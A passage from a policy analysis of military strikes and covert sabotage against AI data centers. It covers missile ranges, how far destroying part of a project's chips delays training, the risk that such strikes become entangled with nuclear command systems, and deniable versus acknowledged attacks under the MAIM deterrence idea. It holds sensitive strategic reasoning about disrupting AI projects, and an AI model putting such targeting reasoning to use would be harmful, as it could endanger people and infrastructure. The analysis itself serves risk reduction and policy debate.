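Distance protected customers better than duplicate equipment did. Amazon's zones within a region are far enough apart to survive a fire or a flood, but they are all within 100 kilometers of each other, and Iran could reach them all. Customers with copies on another continent were mostly able to keep working. An AI developer could also save its model weights by keeping copies that far away, but it would have more trouble moving its computing work. A bank's app needs a modest number of ordinary servers, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of linked AI chips, and few companies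 keep that many idle.

None of the strikes in this case was meant to stop a frontier AI project, so the case provides much less evidence about whether physical strikes could. Ukraine's October strikes on the Russian company Yandex reached sites that housed AI supercomputers, but they will probably have little effect on the global AI race because Russia is years behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

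All of these strikes also took place during existing wars. Iran was already firing at airports, refineries and military bases when it hit Amazon's data centers, so those strikes did not change the kind of conflict it was in. A Chinese missile strike on Texas in peacetime would begin an armed conflict.

### Reaching American and Chinese sites

The Gulf sites are within a few hundred kilometers of Iran. The largest American sites are much farther from China. OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, is about 10,000 kilometers from northeastern China.

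The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military give the DF-27, a missile that may carry conventional warheads, a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. At the upper end, it could reach Alaska, Hawaii and the area around Seattle, but not Texas. Chinese bombers would have to cross the Pacific, refuel on the way and get past American fighters. China is also starting to put land-attack cruise missiles on submarines and ships. These missiles probably have a range of around 1,500 kilometers, so a vessel would have to come close to the American coast to threaten sites far inland.

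China's intercontinental missiles can reach any American data center, but as Delaney notes, American commanders might assume an incoming missile was nuclear. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. It built them to defend against a small attack from North Korea, and China could fire more missiles than they could stop.

The United States has more conventional options. In June 2025, B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear sites and returned without landing. U.S. Tomahawk cruise missiles have a range of about 1,600 kilometers. Since 2022, China has steered new data centers toward its interior, mainly for cheaper land and electricity. One planned cluster, in Guizhou province, is about 600 kilometers from the sea, and another, at Zhongwei in the northwest, is more than 1,000. Tomahawks could reach Guizhou from ships offshore, but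 those ships would be within range of Chinese antiship missiles.

Air defense would matter even more than distance. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense before the B-2s arrived. China's is much stronger, and the United States would probably have to attack the Chinese military's radars and missile batteries before it could send bombers deep into the country to strike a data center. This supports Mazarr's view that neither country could destroy the other's AI infrastructure with conventional weapons alone, though his argument concerns hundreds of targets, and destroying a few might be enough to stop one project.

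Distance from an attacker's territory offers less protection against weapons launched from nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. A similar attack on a data center would be hard to place on Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder, because it would be as violent as a small missile strike but might be as hard to attribute as sabotage. China could also find it more tempting than a long-range missile strike, because it would be less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

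### How long a strike would delay a project

The size of the largest sites gives them some protection. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The plan for Abilene calls for eight buildings totaling about four million square feet, so an explosion in one hall could leave most of the chips working. Meta has bought more than nine square kilometers in Louisiana for a campus it says could grow to five gigawatts.

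A project with several sites is harder still to stop. Suppose a training run has 60 days left and is using all the project's chips, which are divided equally among five sites. If an attack destroys one site and the run can continue on the other four, it proceeds at 80% of its former speed and needs 75 days, a delay of 15 days. In general, destroying a share *f* of the chips turns *D* remaining days into *D*/(1 − *f*). The delay grows quickly as the share rises, and losing three sites would add 90 days.

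The calculation assumes that the work can move freely between sites. Some companies are making that easier. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could train models together. Without such links, the project might have to resume at one site from its latest checkpoint, which would be slower. But a company that also serves customers could shorten the delay by diverting chips from serving them.

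The attack would keep slowing the project after the run finished, because a project that has lost a fifth of its chips needs about five weeks to do what used to take four, until it replaces them. In an intelligence recursion, that delay could compound. Even so, an attacker that wanted to stop a project with many sites would have to hit several of them, probably at about the same time, and the victim would be more likely to see that as the start of a war.

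### Harm to people and the environment

A working data center employs few people for its size, so a strike at night might kill only a handful. A site under construction can have several thousand workers. An attacker that struck before the chips arrived might therefore kill more people and destroy less computing power.

A strike on a data center could also harm people who depend on its services. Data centers run banking apps and cloud services, according to Krieg's interview, and the same buildings may hold hospital records or the systems that dispatch ambulances. An attacker is unlikely to know which customers have working backups.

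CEOBS warns that nobody has properly studied the pollution from these attacks, though many data centers are in populated areas. Burning backup batteries can give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, and many sites store large amounts of diesel for their generators. Water used on the fires can carry metals and firefighting chemicals into drains and soil. Press coverage has mostly been about lost services, so there is little evidence of what people near the damaged sites in the Gulf and Russia have breathed or drunk.

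### Building in remote places

Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. They compare this to how nuclear powers placed missile silos far from major cities. After the strikes on Yandex, a UN adviser urged Europe to reconsider where it builds AI sites, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026).

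Remote sites suit training fairly well because the chips need fast links to each other but not to the public. Even a chatbot's users would hardly notice the delay from the extra distance.

Electricity is a bigger problem. American companies often need about ten years to get permission for a long high-voltage line and build it, which no developer in a close race would accept. The line itself would be affordable, since lines in the United States cost a few million dollars per mile. At $4 million per mile, 100 miles would cost $400 million, a little over 1% of the price of a $30 billion cluster. To avoid the wait, a developer could generate power on site if it could get the turbines. It would also have to persuade engineers to live there and provide its own firefighters, since the nearest town might have only a few.

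Remote siting also protects nearby residents more than it protects the project. The owner pays for it, but the chips are no safer unless the site is also harder to reach or better defended, so companies have little reason to choose it without subsidies or rules. Governments may hesitate too, because a rival can more easily justify an attack that kills few civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept that, since MAIM needs a believable way to threaten an AI project without putting a city at risk, but a government that expects to be the target probably would not.

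Some of the emptiest land in the United States is near nuclear weapons. In July 2025, two companies announced a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming. An Air Force base beside the city operates about 150 nuclear missiles in silos across Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. If American commanders saw missiles heading for that area, they might mistake a strike on the data center for an attack on the nuclear missiles.

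## AI computing shared with military and nuclear command systems

A strike on a data center could look like preparation for nuclear war, even with no missiles nearby, because the same building, power line or cable might also support the systems leaders use to detect a nuclear attack or order a response. Nuclear strategists call this sharing entanglement. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) explain in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that American early-warning satellites and radars detect nuclear attacks but also trigger defenses against conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war would have a reason to attack them.

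In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls an attack "incidental" if it is meant to help win a conventional war but also damages the enemy's nuclear command and control. His earlier article, *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The article is mainly about warning and communications systems, but the same reasoning applies to any computing that nuclear forces depend on.

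### Three routes to nuclear escalation

Acton calls one route to escalation "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. For example, he says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that Russia might attack American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defenses in Europe, and Washington might mistake this for preparation for nuclear war.

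A shared communications link could cause the same mistake. If China cut the fiber-optic cables to an American AI campus, and those cables also carried data from a missile-warning radar, American commanders would lose the radar data, as they might at the start of a nuclear attack. Even without an outage, an intruder who only wanted to read a laboratory's files could cause alarm if discovered on equipment that also handles warning data.

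Crisis instability is the danger that a state will take drastic steps because it fears losing its nuclear weapons. Acton and his coauthors associate it mainly with China and Russia, since the United States has less reason to fear that either could disarm it. American hackers could, for example, black out a Chinese computing cluster by attacking a regional power grid that also supplied a missile base. The base would probably have generators, but its commanders might expect an attack on the missiles next.

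Almost all Chinese analysts trust their country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing might still move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, which the United States could mistake for preparation to launch. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering a policy of launching its missiles before incoming ones landed. Under that policy, losing its warning systems would frighten Beijing much more.

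The remaining route to escalation, the damage-limitation window, might come into play later in a war. The United States plans to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. To do this, it has to find mobile missiles, which requires satellites, communications and extensive analysis. If the enemy starts destroying those systems, Washington may fear losing this ability and escalate while it still has it.

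A strike on a data center could be misread if the building analyzed images of Chinese missile launchers in one hall while a company trained a model in the next. China might strike the building to stop the training, and American officials might think China was trying to hide the launchers. Acton later added a preface to stress that he does not expect damage-limitation operations to work against China or Russia. The risk exists as long as leaders are reluctant to give up the option.

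The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster. But if a commercial data center handled nuclear command or warning work, an attacker could cross this published nuclear threshold without knowing it.

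### Military work on commercial AI computing

The military can run a finished AI model on far fewer chips than it takes to train one, and in a different building. Destroying the campus where a model was trained would therefore not disable the military's copy.

There is good evidence that the American military routinely uses commercial computing and AI. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, covering work from unclassified to top secret. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototype AI tools for the military. These prototypes became the basis for AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle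 obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted.

During the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). A more recent tool is meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

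The arrangements also change quickly. After Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon began replacing them on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that it had replaced about 90% by September 2026 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said Maven, a system used for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier. A rival that identified in January which companies' computers supported Maven might have had outdated information by summer.

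Less is public about China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces. Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement notices and patents showed growing military interest in DeepSeek's models. The following month, the Financial Times described a White House memo accusing Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business, of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied it, and the newspaper could not verify the claim. None of these reports identifies a particular data center that does military work.

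The evidence is thinnest for nuclear command. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI in a "tailored" way to speed up human decisions. The essay also reports that American nuclear command and control has more than 250 separate systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that nuclear command is one of the five main lines of work in a Pentagon strategy for connecting the armed forces' networks.

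Two projects are more closely related to missile warning. In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the Space Force recognize false missile tracks, according to Agahi. In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that could combine satellite images, radar data and classified reports on missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for results within five seconds and a direct connection to automated command systems. It describes software built for cloud computing but does not mention nuclear warning or specify where the software would run.

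There is no public evidence that missile warning or nuclear launch orders depend on a commercial data center that trains AI models. But governments would keep such an arrangement secret, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### What the Gulf data centers did for the military

Iran has justified its attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers partly by claiming that the centers help the American military. In March 2026, its Fars News Agency announced that Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The wording suggests that Iran did not know what the site was used for.

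Fortune also reported that the American military used Amazon's cloud for some of its work, including running Claude for intelligence. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that this was the unclassified version of Claude, and that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) asserts that the cloud used by Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. It cites reports that Claude helped identify targets and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon has data centers on several continents, so those reports do not show that any targeting work took place in the Gulf.

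Pentagon contract rules make it less likely that cloud companies stored Pentagon data in the Gulf. The rules generally require these companies to keep government data in the United States or its territories, unless it is on military premises or a contracting officer approves another location. An officer could have approved the Gulf to give users there faster responses, but nobody has published such an approval.

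Iran has also given reasons unrelated to military computing. The Revolutionary Guards called the July missile attack retaliation for the strike on Iran's nuclear plant. They described another attack as a response to assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it highly likely that Iran hit the sites in the United Arab Emirates on purpose. But the target list that an Iranian news agency published afterward also included American technology companies' offices, which fits an effort to pressure the companies at least as well as an effort to disable a military system. CNN similarly describes the data centers as part of a campaign of economic pressure that also hit refineries and tourist attractions (Egypt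 Independent).

The Gulf strikes show that a government may attack a data center that it only suspects of doing military work. They do not test the routes to nuclear war that Acton describes, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and nobody has shown that the sites supported American nuclear forces.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

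Other nuclear powers have been less clear. The Modern War Institute essay reports that Russia seems to have kept Perimeter, a semiautomated Soviet system for passing launch authority downward if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. If it meant this literally, even a limited attack on a network shared with that system could be catastrophic.

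The promise by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether it also covers the information behind that decision. Herbert Lin of Stanford University points out that when governments promise to keep a human "in the loop", they often leave unclear whether this includes assessing warning data. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States went further than most, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

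More recent proposals would make these promises into working rules. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how AI could make its safeguards fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

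Human control would not prevent the mistakes that Acton describes. A president could have complete control over American nuclear weapons and still wrongly believe that China had disabled a warning system on purpose.

### A strike that also disrupts missile warning

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, China uses drones launched from nearby to destroy the power equipment at an American AI campus in order to stop a training run. One hall on the campus also contains software that combines satellite and radar data to identify missile launches and track China's mobile launchers. This arrangement is hypothetical, but the software resembles what DIU has asked companies to build.

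| Time | What Chinese leaders know | What American leaders know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | The campus is training a leading model. They have not heard of the warning software. | A few officers know about the software, but most officials who work on AI do not. |
| First minutes | The drones have hit the power equipment. | The campus has lost power, and warning analysts have lost their combined display. Satellites and radars still work and show no launch. Nobody is sure who attacked. |
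| First hours | The training run has stopped. American bombers are going on alert, which seems excessive after an attack on a company. | China is the main suspect, and disabling warning systems is a plausible first step in a nuclear attack. |
| Next day | The bombers are still on alert, so China disperses its mobile missiles to protect them. | Chinese missiles are leaving their bases, and without the software they are harder to follow. |
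| After China explains | They have told Washington that they only meant to stop the AI project. | The explanation may be true, but China would say the same if it were preparing a larger attack. |

Both governments are acting rationally. Chinese leaders don't know what they have disabled, so the American alert looks to them like preparation for an attack. Washington could explain the alert by telling them about the software, but that would reveal a weakness in its warning system during a crisis.

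The fear of an immediate nuclear attack would probably fade first. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from China to the United States, and the satellites could still detect a launch. The damage-limitation problem could get worse over several days because the Chinese missiles would keep moving while the tracking software was down.

A working backup could prevent much of this. DIU wants software packaged so that it can run on different computers, and a copy at another site might restore the display within minutes. The crisis also requires the Pentagon to have put important warning software next to a likely target, which its planners would have good reason to avoid.

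### Separating AI training from military work

The simplest remedy is to keep military work out of the data centers that train leading models. This should be fairly easy for the armed forces, because running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one and classified work already requires isolated computers. It would be less convenient for AI companies, which may want to switch the same chips between training and serving customers.

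Keeping nuclear command systems and AI data centers in separate buildings is not enough if they share a substation or a cable. A government would need to check the power and communications of anything connected to nuclear command, and keep a backup on a different grid. Acton suggests putting one senior official in charge of reducing the risks of inadvertent escalation. For AI, that official could review any plan to move warning software into a commercial data center or to attack a rival's data center.

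A government could also declare that certain training centers do no military work. This would help a cautious attacker avoid hitting the wrong building, but the declaration would be hard to verify because a site's owner could install different software hours after an inspection. A rival might trust the declaration only if it came with regular monitoring, or might ignore it altogether.

The main objection to separating AI computing from military and nuclear command systems is that it makes an AI project safer to attack. Acton and colleagues think China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, because mixing them can deter American attacks on the conventional ones. A government that feared a strike on its AI project could likewise shield it by putting missile-warning computers in the same building.

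But sharing a data center with nuclear command systems can deter only a rival that knows about it. If the sharing is secret, it creates a danger of nuclear escalation without discouraging an attack, as in the Taiwan example. Announcing the arrangement might discourage an attack, but one that happened anyway would also damage the warning system. A government with a secure nuclear force has better ways to protect a data center, such as air defenses or spare sites.

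Separation could also help an enemy that wants to attack military computing, because each data center declared free of it is one fewer place to search. This matters if there are only a few possible locations, but much less if the work could be at any of hundreds of data centers and military bases. A government can declare that a campus does no nuclear work without revealing where that work takes place, and the largest training campuses are easy to find anyway.

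Cooperation would be difficult. Acton and colleagues found that officials in China and Russia did not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, so they had little reason to prepare for it. Acton has suggested a norm against hacking nuclear command systems, but he admits it would be hard to define and implement. If the norm also covered AI, each side would have to know which of the other's data centers it protected.

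The United States could move its own warning software without waiting for an agreement. That would make a Chinese strike on an American training center less likely to cause a nuclear crisis, but would not reduce the danger of an American strike on a Chinese one.

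## Covert, deniable and acknowledged attacks

A government's response to an attack depends partly on who knows about it and whether the attacker admits responsibility. In the Taiwan example, American bombers went on alert before anyone in Washington was sure who had sent the drones. Attacks can fall into four categories, but escalation ladders usually distinguish only covert attacks from open ones.

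| Condition | What the victim's government knows | What the attacker has admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | It does not know that anyone attacked, though it may have noticed the damage | Nothing |
| Detected but unattributed | It knows that someone attacked, but is not confident who | Nothing |
| Attributed but unacknowledged | It is confident who attacked, rightly or wrongly | Nothing, and it may have denied responsibility |
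| Acknowledged | It has the attacker's own word | Responsibility, in public or privately to the victim |

Whether an attack is covert, deniable or acknowledged can also depend on the audience. An intelligence agency may know who carried out an attack that the public has never heard of.

Stuxnet moved through several of these conditions. It went undetected until 2010 and was briefly unattributed before suspicion settled on the United States and Israel. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) notes that current and former American officials later acknowledged responsibility anonymously. Neither government has officially confirmed its involvement. An attacker can decide when to confess, but it cannot retract a confession or control when investigators find the evidence.

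### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson (2018) argues that a government that catches a rival secretly attacking its forces often keeps quiet about it, because both sides want to keep the war limited. If the public learned of the attack, it might demand retaliation, and the rival's public might then demand a response to that. A state that hides its part in a war also shows its opponent that it does not want a larger one. Carson calls this shared secrecy collusion, though the two sides rarely discuss it.

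Carson's most striking case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a set of reviews with a reply from Carson, gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, though such wartime counts are usually too high. The Soviet planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and commanders kept the pilots away from places where UN forces could capture them.

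American intelligence knew about the Soviet involvement. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA thought as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The US government kept the secret anyway and declassified most of the documents only about half a century later.

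Carson's theory explains what leaders did and why in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. That is good evidence that leaders sometimes think this way. But the wars in his main case studies all stayed limited, so they cannot show how often secrecy fails to contain a war.

The argument needs several conditions, some of which Carson states and some of which his reviewers point out.

| Condition | Soviet pilots in Korea | Secret attack on an American AI project |
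|---|---|---|
| Both governments fear a wider war more than they fear losing | Yes | Doubtful if they think the project will decide their survival |
| The public would demand a response if it knew | Probably | Probably |
| The operation is small enough to hide | Yes, in the air over enemy-held land | Yes for slow sabotage, no for a missile strike |
| Everyone who knows keeps quiet | Yes, including China | Unlikely |
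| Leaders can keep quiet without looking weak | Yes, since American forces were already fighting in Korea | Only if they are visibly doing something else |

John Schuessler, a reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, thinks the first condition explains much of the restraint. In his view, the great powers fought these wars in secret because they could accept losing them. He does not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. By the same reasoning, restraint could fail in a conflict over an AI project that either government considered vital. Still, even leaders who felt they could not accept losing the race would have reason to fear a nuclear war, so they might keep quiet about an attack and retaliate in secret.

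Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, doubts that the leader of a democracy can safely attack in secret. Voters may think the leader is doing nothing, and they may be angrier if they later learn of the attack. Carson replies that a president can brief hawkish legislators privately, or combine secret measures with a milder public response. Either would be possible after an attack on an AI company, though each briefing adds people who could leak.

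The Korean War also differs from an attack on AI because Soviet and American pilots fought over a third country, while sabotage of a data center in Texas would damage property on American soil. Leaders would find such an attack harder to excuse if it became public.

### Deniability that convinces nobody

A state can benefit from not acknowledging an operation even when the victim knows who was responsible. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that "plausible deniability" was often implausible, even early in the Cold War. British officials were franker about this in the 1960s, when they distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. Nobody could prove that Britain was behind an untraceable operation, and ideally nobody would suspect it. Ministers could still deny a deniable operation in Parliament despite reasonable evidence against them, so it could be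 attributed but unacknowledged.

In the mid-1960s, Britain secretly supported a war against Egyptian interests in Yemen. Egypt's President Nasser knew so much about it that he sent the organizers a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich argue that open secrets of this kind let a state show determination while leaving both sides a way to avoid open war. But British special forces raids against Indonesia did not have the intended effect because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor. They conclude that a covert attack can send a message only if the target can see and understand it.

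One example is close to a physical strike on an AI project. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that Israel and the United States believed was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing, partly so that President Assad would not feel forced to respond. Syria complained that aircraft had entered its airspace but did not admit losing a reactor, and it soon cleared the site. It did not retaliate, even after the United States published its evidence the following April. Israel acknowledged the strike only in 2018. A strike on a remote building with no customers was much easier to keep quiet than a strike on a commercial data center would be.

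An attacker might also get credit for damage it did not cause. In the 1980s, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was arming Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Britain ended up hinting at more than it was doing. A government could similarly hint that it was behind a rival's failed training run. This would take almost no money or effort, but the rival might retaliate for an ordinary accident.

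### Attackers who claim credit

Poznansky and Perkoski argue that an attacker's decision to claim a cyberattack depends largely on what it wants. A state that only wants to steal information or damage equipment gains nothing by admitting the attack, and may lose its access. A state that wants the victim to change its behavior has more reason to claim the attack, because that shows it could attack again. In a later academic paper, described in UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, they argue that states may be able to pursue many of the same goals with cyber operations as with conventional forces.

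An attacker that claims responsibility publicly impresses other rivals as well as the victim. If it tells only the victim, the victim's leaders can give in more easily, because they can pretend not to know who attacked and so face less pressure to retaliate.

Attackers can sometimes make demands without identifying themselves. In 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace stole data from Sony and told it not to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea denied involvement, but Poznansky and Perkoski consider the blackmail a partial success. It worked without a confession because Sony knew what the hackers had taken. A state that had stolen a laboratory's model weights could also threaten anonymously to publish them, but one threatening future sabotage would have to show that it could carry it out.

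The theory is hard to test because, if an attacker confesses privately and the victim gives in, both have reason to hide what happened. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a victim does not know who attacked it or is pretending not to know.

### Why silence would be harder to keep

During the Korean War, the people who knew about the Soviet pilots mostly worked for governments that wanted to keep the secret. An AI company would probably discover an attack on its systems before its government did, and it might call in an outside security firm, which are often firms that publish what they find. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* dates the start of prominent private accusations against states to February 2013, when the security firm Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of hacking 141 companies over seven years. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have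 identified who was behind much of the most significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom.

Investors also expect to hear about serious attacks. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule required companies listed in the United States to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors. The attorney general could delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. A government could therefore gain time for quiet diplomacy, but only by letting more officials and company lawyers know about the attack.

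Cloud customers notice an outage within minutes. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, Amazon reported vaguely that "objects" had hit its infrastructure, but that account held for less than two days. Winter-Levy adds that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators have made all covert operations harder to hide.

Some attacks on AI would still be easy to keep quiet. A training run has no customers to notice a disruption, and a slow or failed run may look like an ordinary technical problem. OpenAI kept a 2023 breach of its systems out of the news until the following year. But if a company also hides an attack from its own government, political leaders miss the attacker's message and cannot choose a quiet response. They may then learn of the attack when the public does and have little time to think.

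### The outages of November 2026

People may also suspect an attack when there was none. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure stopped flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

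The next day, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were not an orchestrated foreign attack. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said investigators had found no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Leaders can evidently come under pressure over an attack that did not happen. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that members of the public and lawmakers in both parties had feared that foreign adversaries were secretly responsible. Conspiracy theories spread online. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reports that the administration also faced growing criticism of its response.

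Denials are less reassuring once people know that governments sometimes hide attacks. An official following Carson's logic would deny a real attack in much the same words as one that never happened. The November denial was easier to believe because a cover-up would have required several companies and agencies to take part. If a single secret AI project failed, a denial would be harder to believe because there would be fewer independent witnesses.

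There was also some reason for suspicion. Hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, an incident Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention alongside the outages. An investigator who finds one real intrusion in a week of other failures may be tempted to blame it for those too.

The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he would ask companies to share more information about major software patches before they install them. AI developers could similarly tell a trusted agency about their planned updates. If a cluster failed an hour after one, officials would have an innocent explanation to check first. But a list of planned updates would also help an attacker choose when to strike, so the agency would have to guard it well.

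### Whether a hidden attack can deter

Secrecy reduces the pressure to retaliate, but an attack that nobody notices cannot warn or deter anyone. If a developer thinks a bug ruined its training run, it will try to fix the bug and start again. It might even abandon a good method that seems not to work. The attack gains some time but doesn't show the developer where the red line is.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would work less well than nuclear deterrence, partly because attackers are hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whether or not it could prove who was responsible. They are right that a risk can discourage people even when they have no one to blame for it. For example, a company might decide not to build on a flood plain because of the risk of flooding.

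The threat of sabotage deters a developer only if it believes that its own choices affect the risk. Suppose that sabotage would delay the developer by six months, and that it puts the chance of sabotage at 60% if it starts an intelligence recursion and 10% if it does not. Starting the recursion then adds an expected delay of three months. If it thinks the chance is 50% even without a recursion, starting one adds only about 18 days, which would hardly discourage a company hoping to gain years. Rivals therefore weaken their own deterrent if they often sabotage developers that have not started a recursion.

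After a failure, the developer also has to decide whether someone caused it. Suppose that 5 in 100 projects like this one are sabotaged, that sabotage always causes a serious slowdown, and that ordinary faults cause an equally serious one in a fifth of the rest. Of the 24 projects that slow down, five were sabotaged, so a developer with no other evidence should put the chance of sabotage at about 21%. It would probably keep looking for a fault. If it initially believed that rivals sabotage 30 projects in 100, it should put the chance at about 68% after the same slowdown.

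A state could raise that expectation by announcing that it will sabotage any recursion, then denying each attack. This would link the risk of sabotage to the red line without forcing the victim to respond to a confession. Israel has long taken a similar approach, declaring that it will not let its enemies acquire nuclear weapons while saying little about many of its operations against them. But the announcement also makes ordinary failures look like attacks. In the example, 14 of the 44 projects that slow down have not been sabotaged, yet their owners have new reason to retaliate.

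Attribution matters more for the early attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja want to serve as warnings. The developer would have to notice such an attack and connect it with the recursion rather than, say, a trade dispute. Its government would also need to know which rival to negotiate with, since several might fear the project and want different things. Sabotage meant to persuade a project's owner therefore usually can't stay hidden, although sabotage meant only to delay the project can.

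### When admitting an attack is safer

An attacker may want to admit responsibility if its victim is likely to imagine something worse. In the Taiwan example, China's explanation did not fully reassure Washington, but silence would have left Washington to guess. Admission helps most when the attacker includes details the victim can check, such as exactly which systems it entered.

Acknowledging an attack can also keep the victim from blaming someone else. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and left false clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack more than two years later. If similar clues led Washington to blame Russia for Chinese sabotage of an AI laboratory, the mistake could cause a crisis between two nuclear powers. China would then have a strong reason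 to confess, at least privately, but it would have to prove its claim, perhaps with technical details that only the saboteur could know.

An attacker may also admit an attack because it wants to make a demand, since a developer has little reason to comply if it does not know who can stop the sabotage. A private admission will often be enough. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents, although neither has said that it is meant for admitting attacks.

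Admission could also help change what states consider acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage that stops a dangerous AI project. But Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that covert acts states refuse to admit cannot count as evidence of state practice, which helps form international law. A state that wanted others to accept such sabotage as self-defense would eventually have to defend it in public.

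If a private admission leaks, the attacker loses its deniability, and the victim's leaders have to explain why they concealed an attack on their own country. They may then feel they have to retaliate more harshly than they would have at the start.

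## Signaling that a strike has limited aims

An attacker that admits to a strike still has to persuade the victim that no larger war is coming. A victim that expects more attacks has reason to hit back while it still can. The attacker therefore has to explain what it wants, what it will not do and, as with sanctions, what would end the pressure.

### Costly signals

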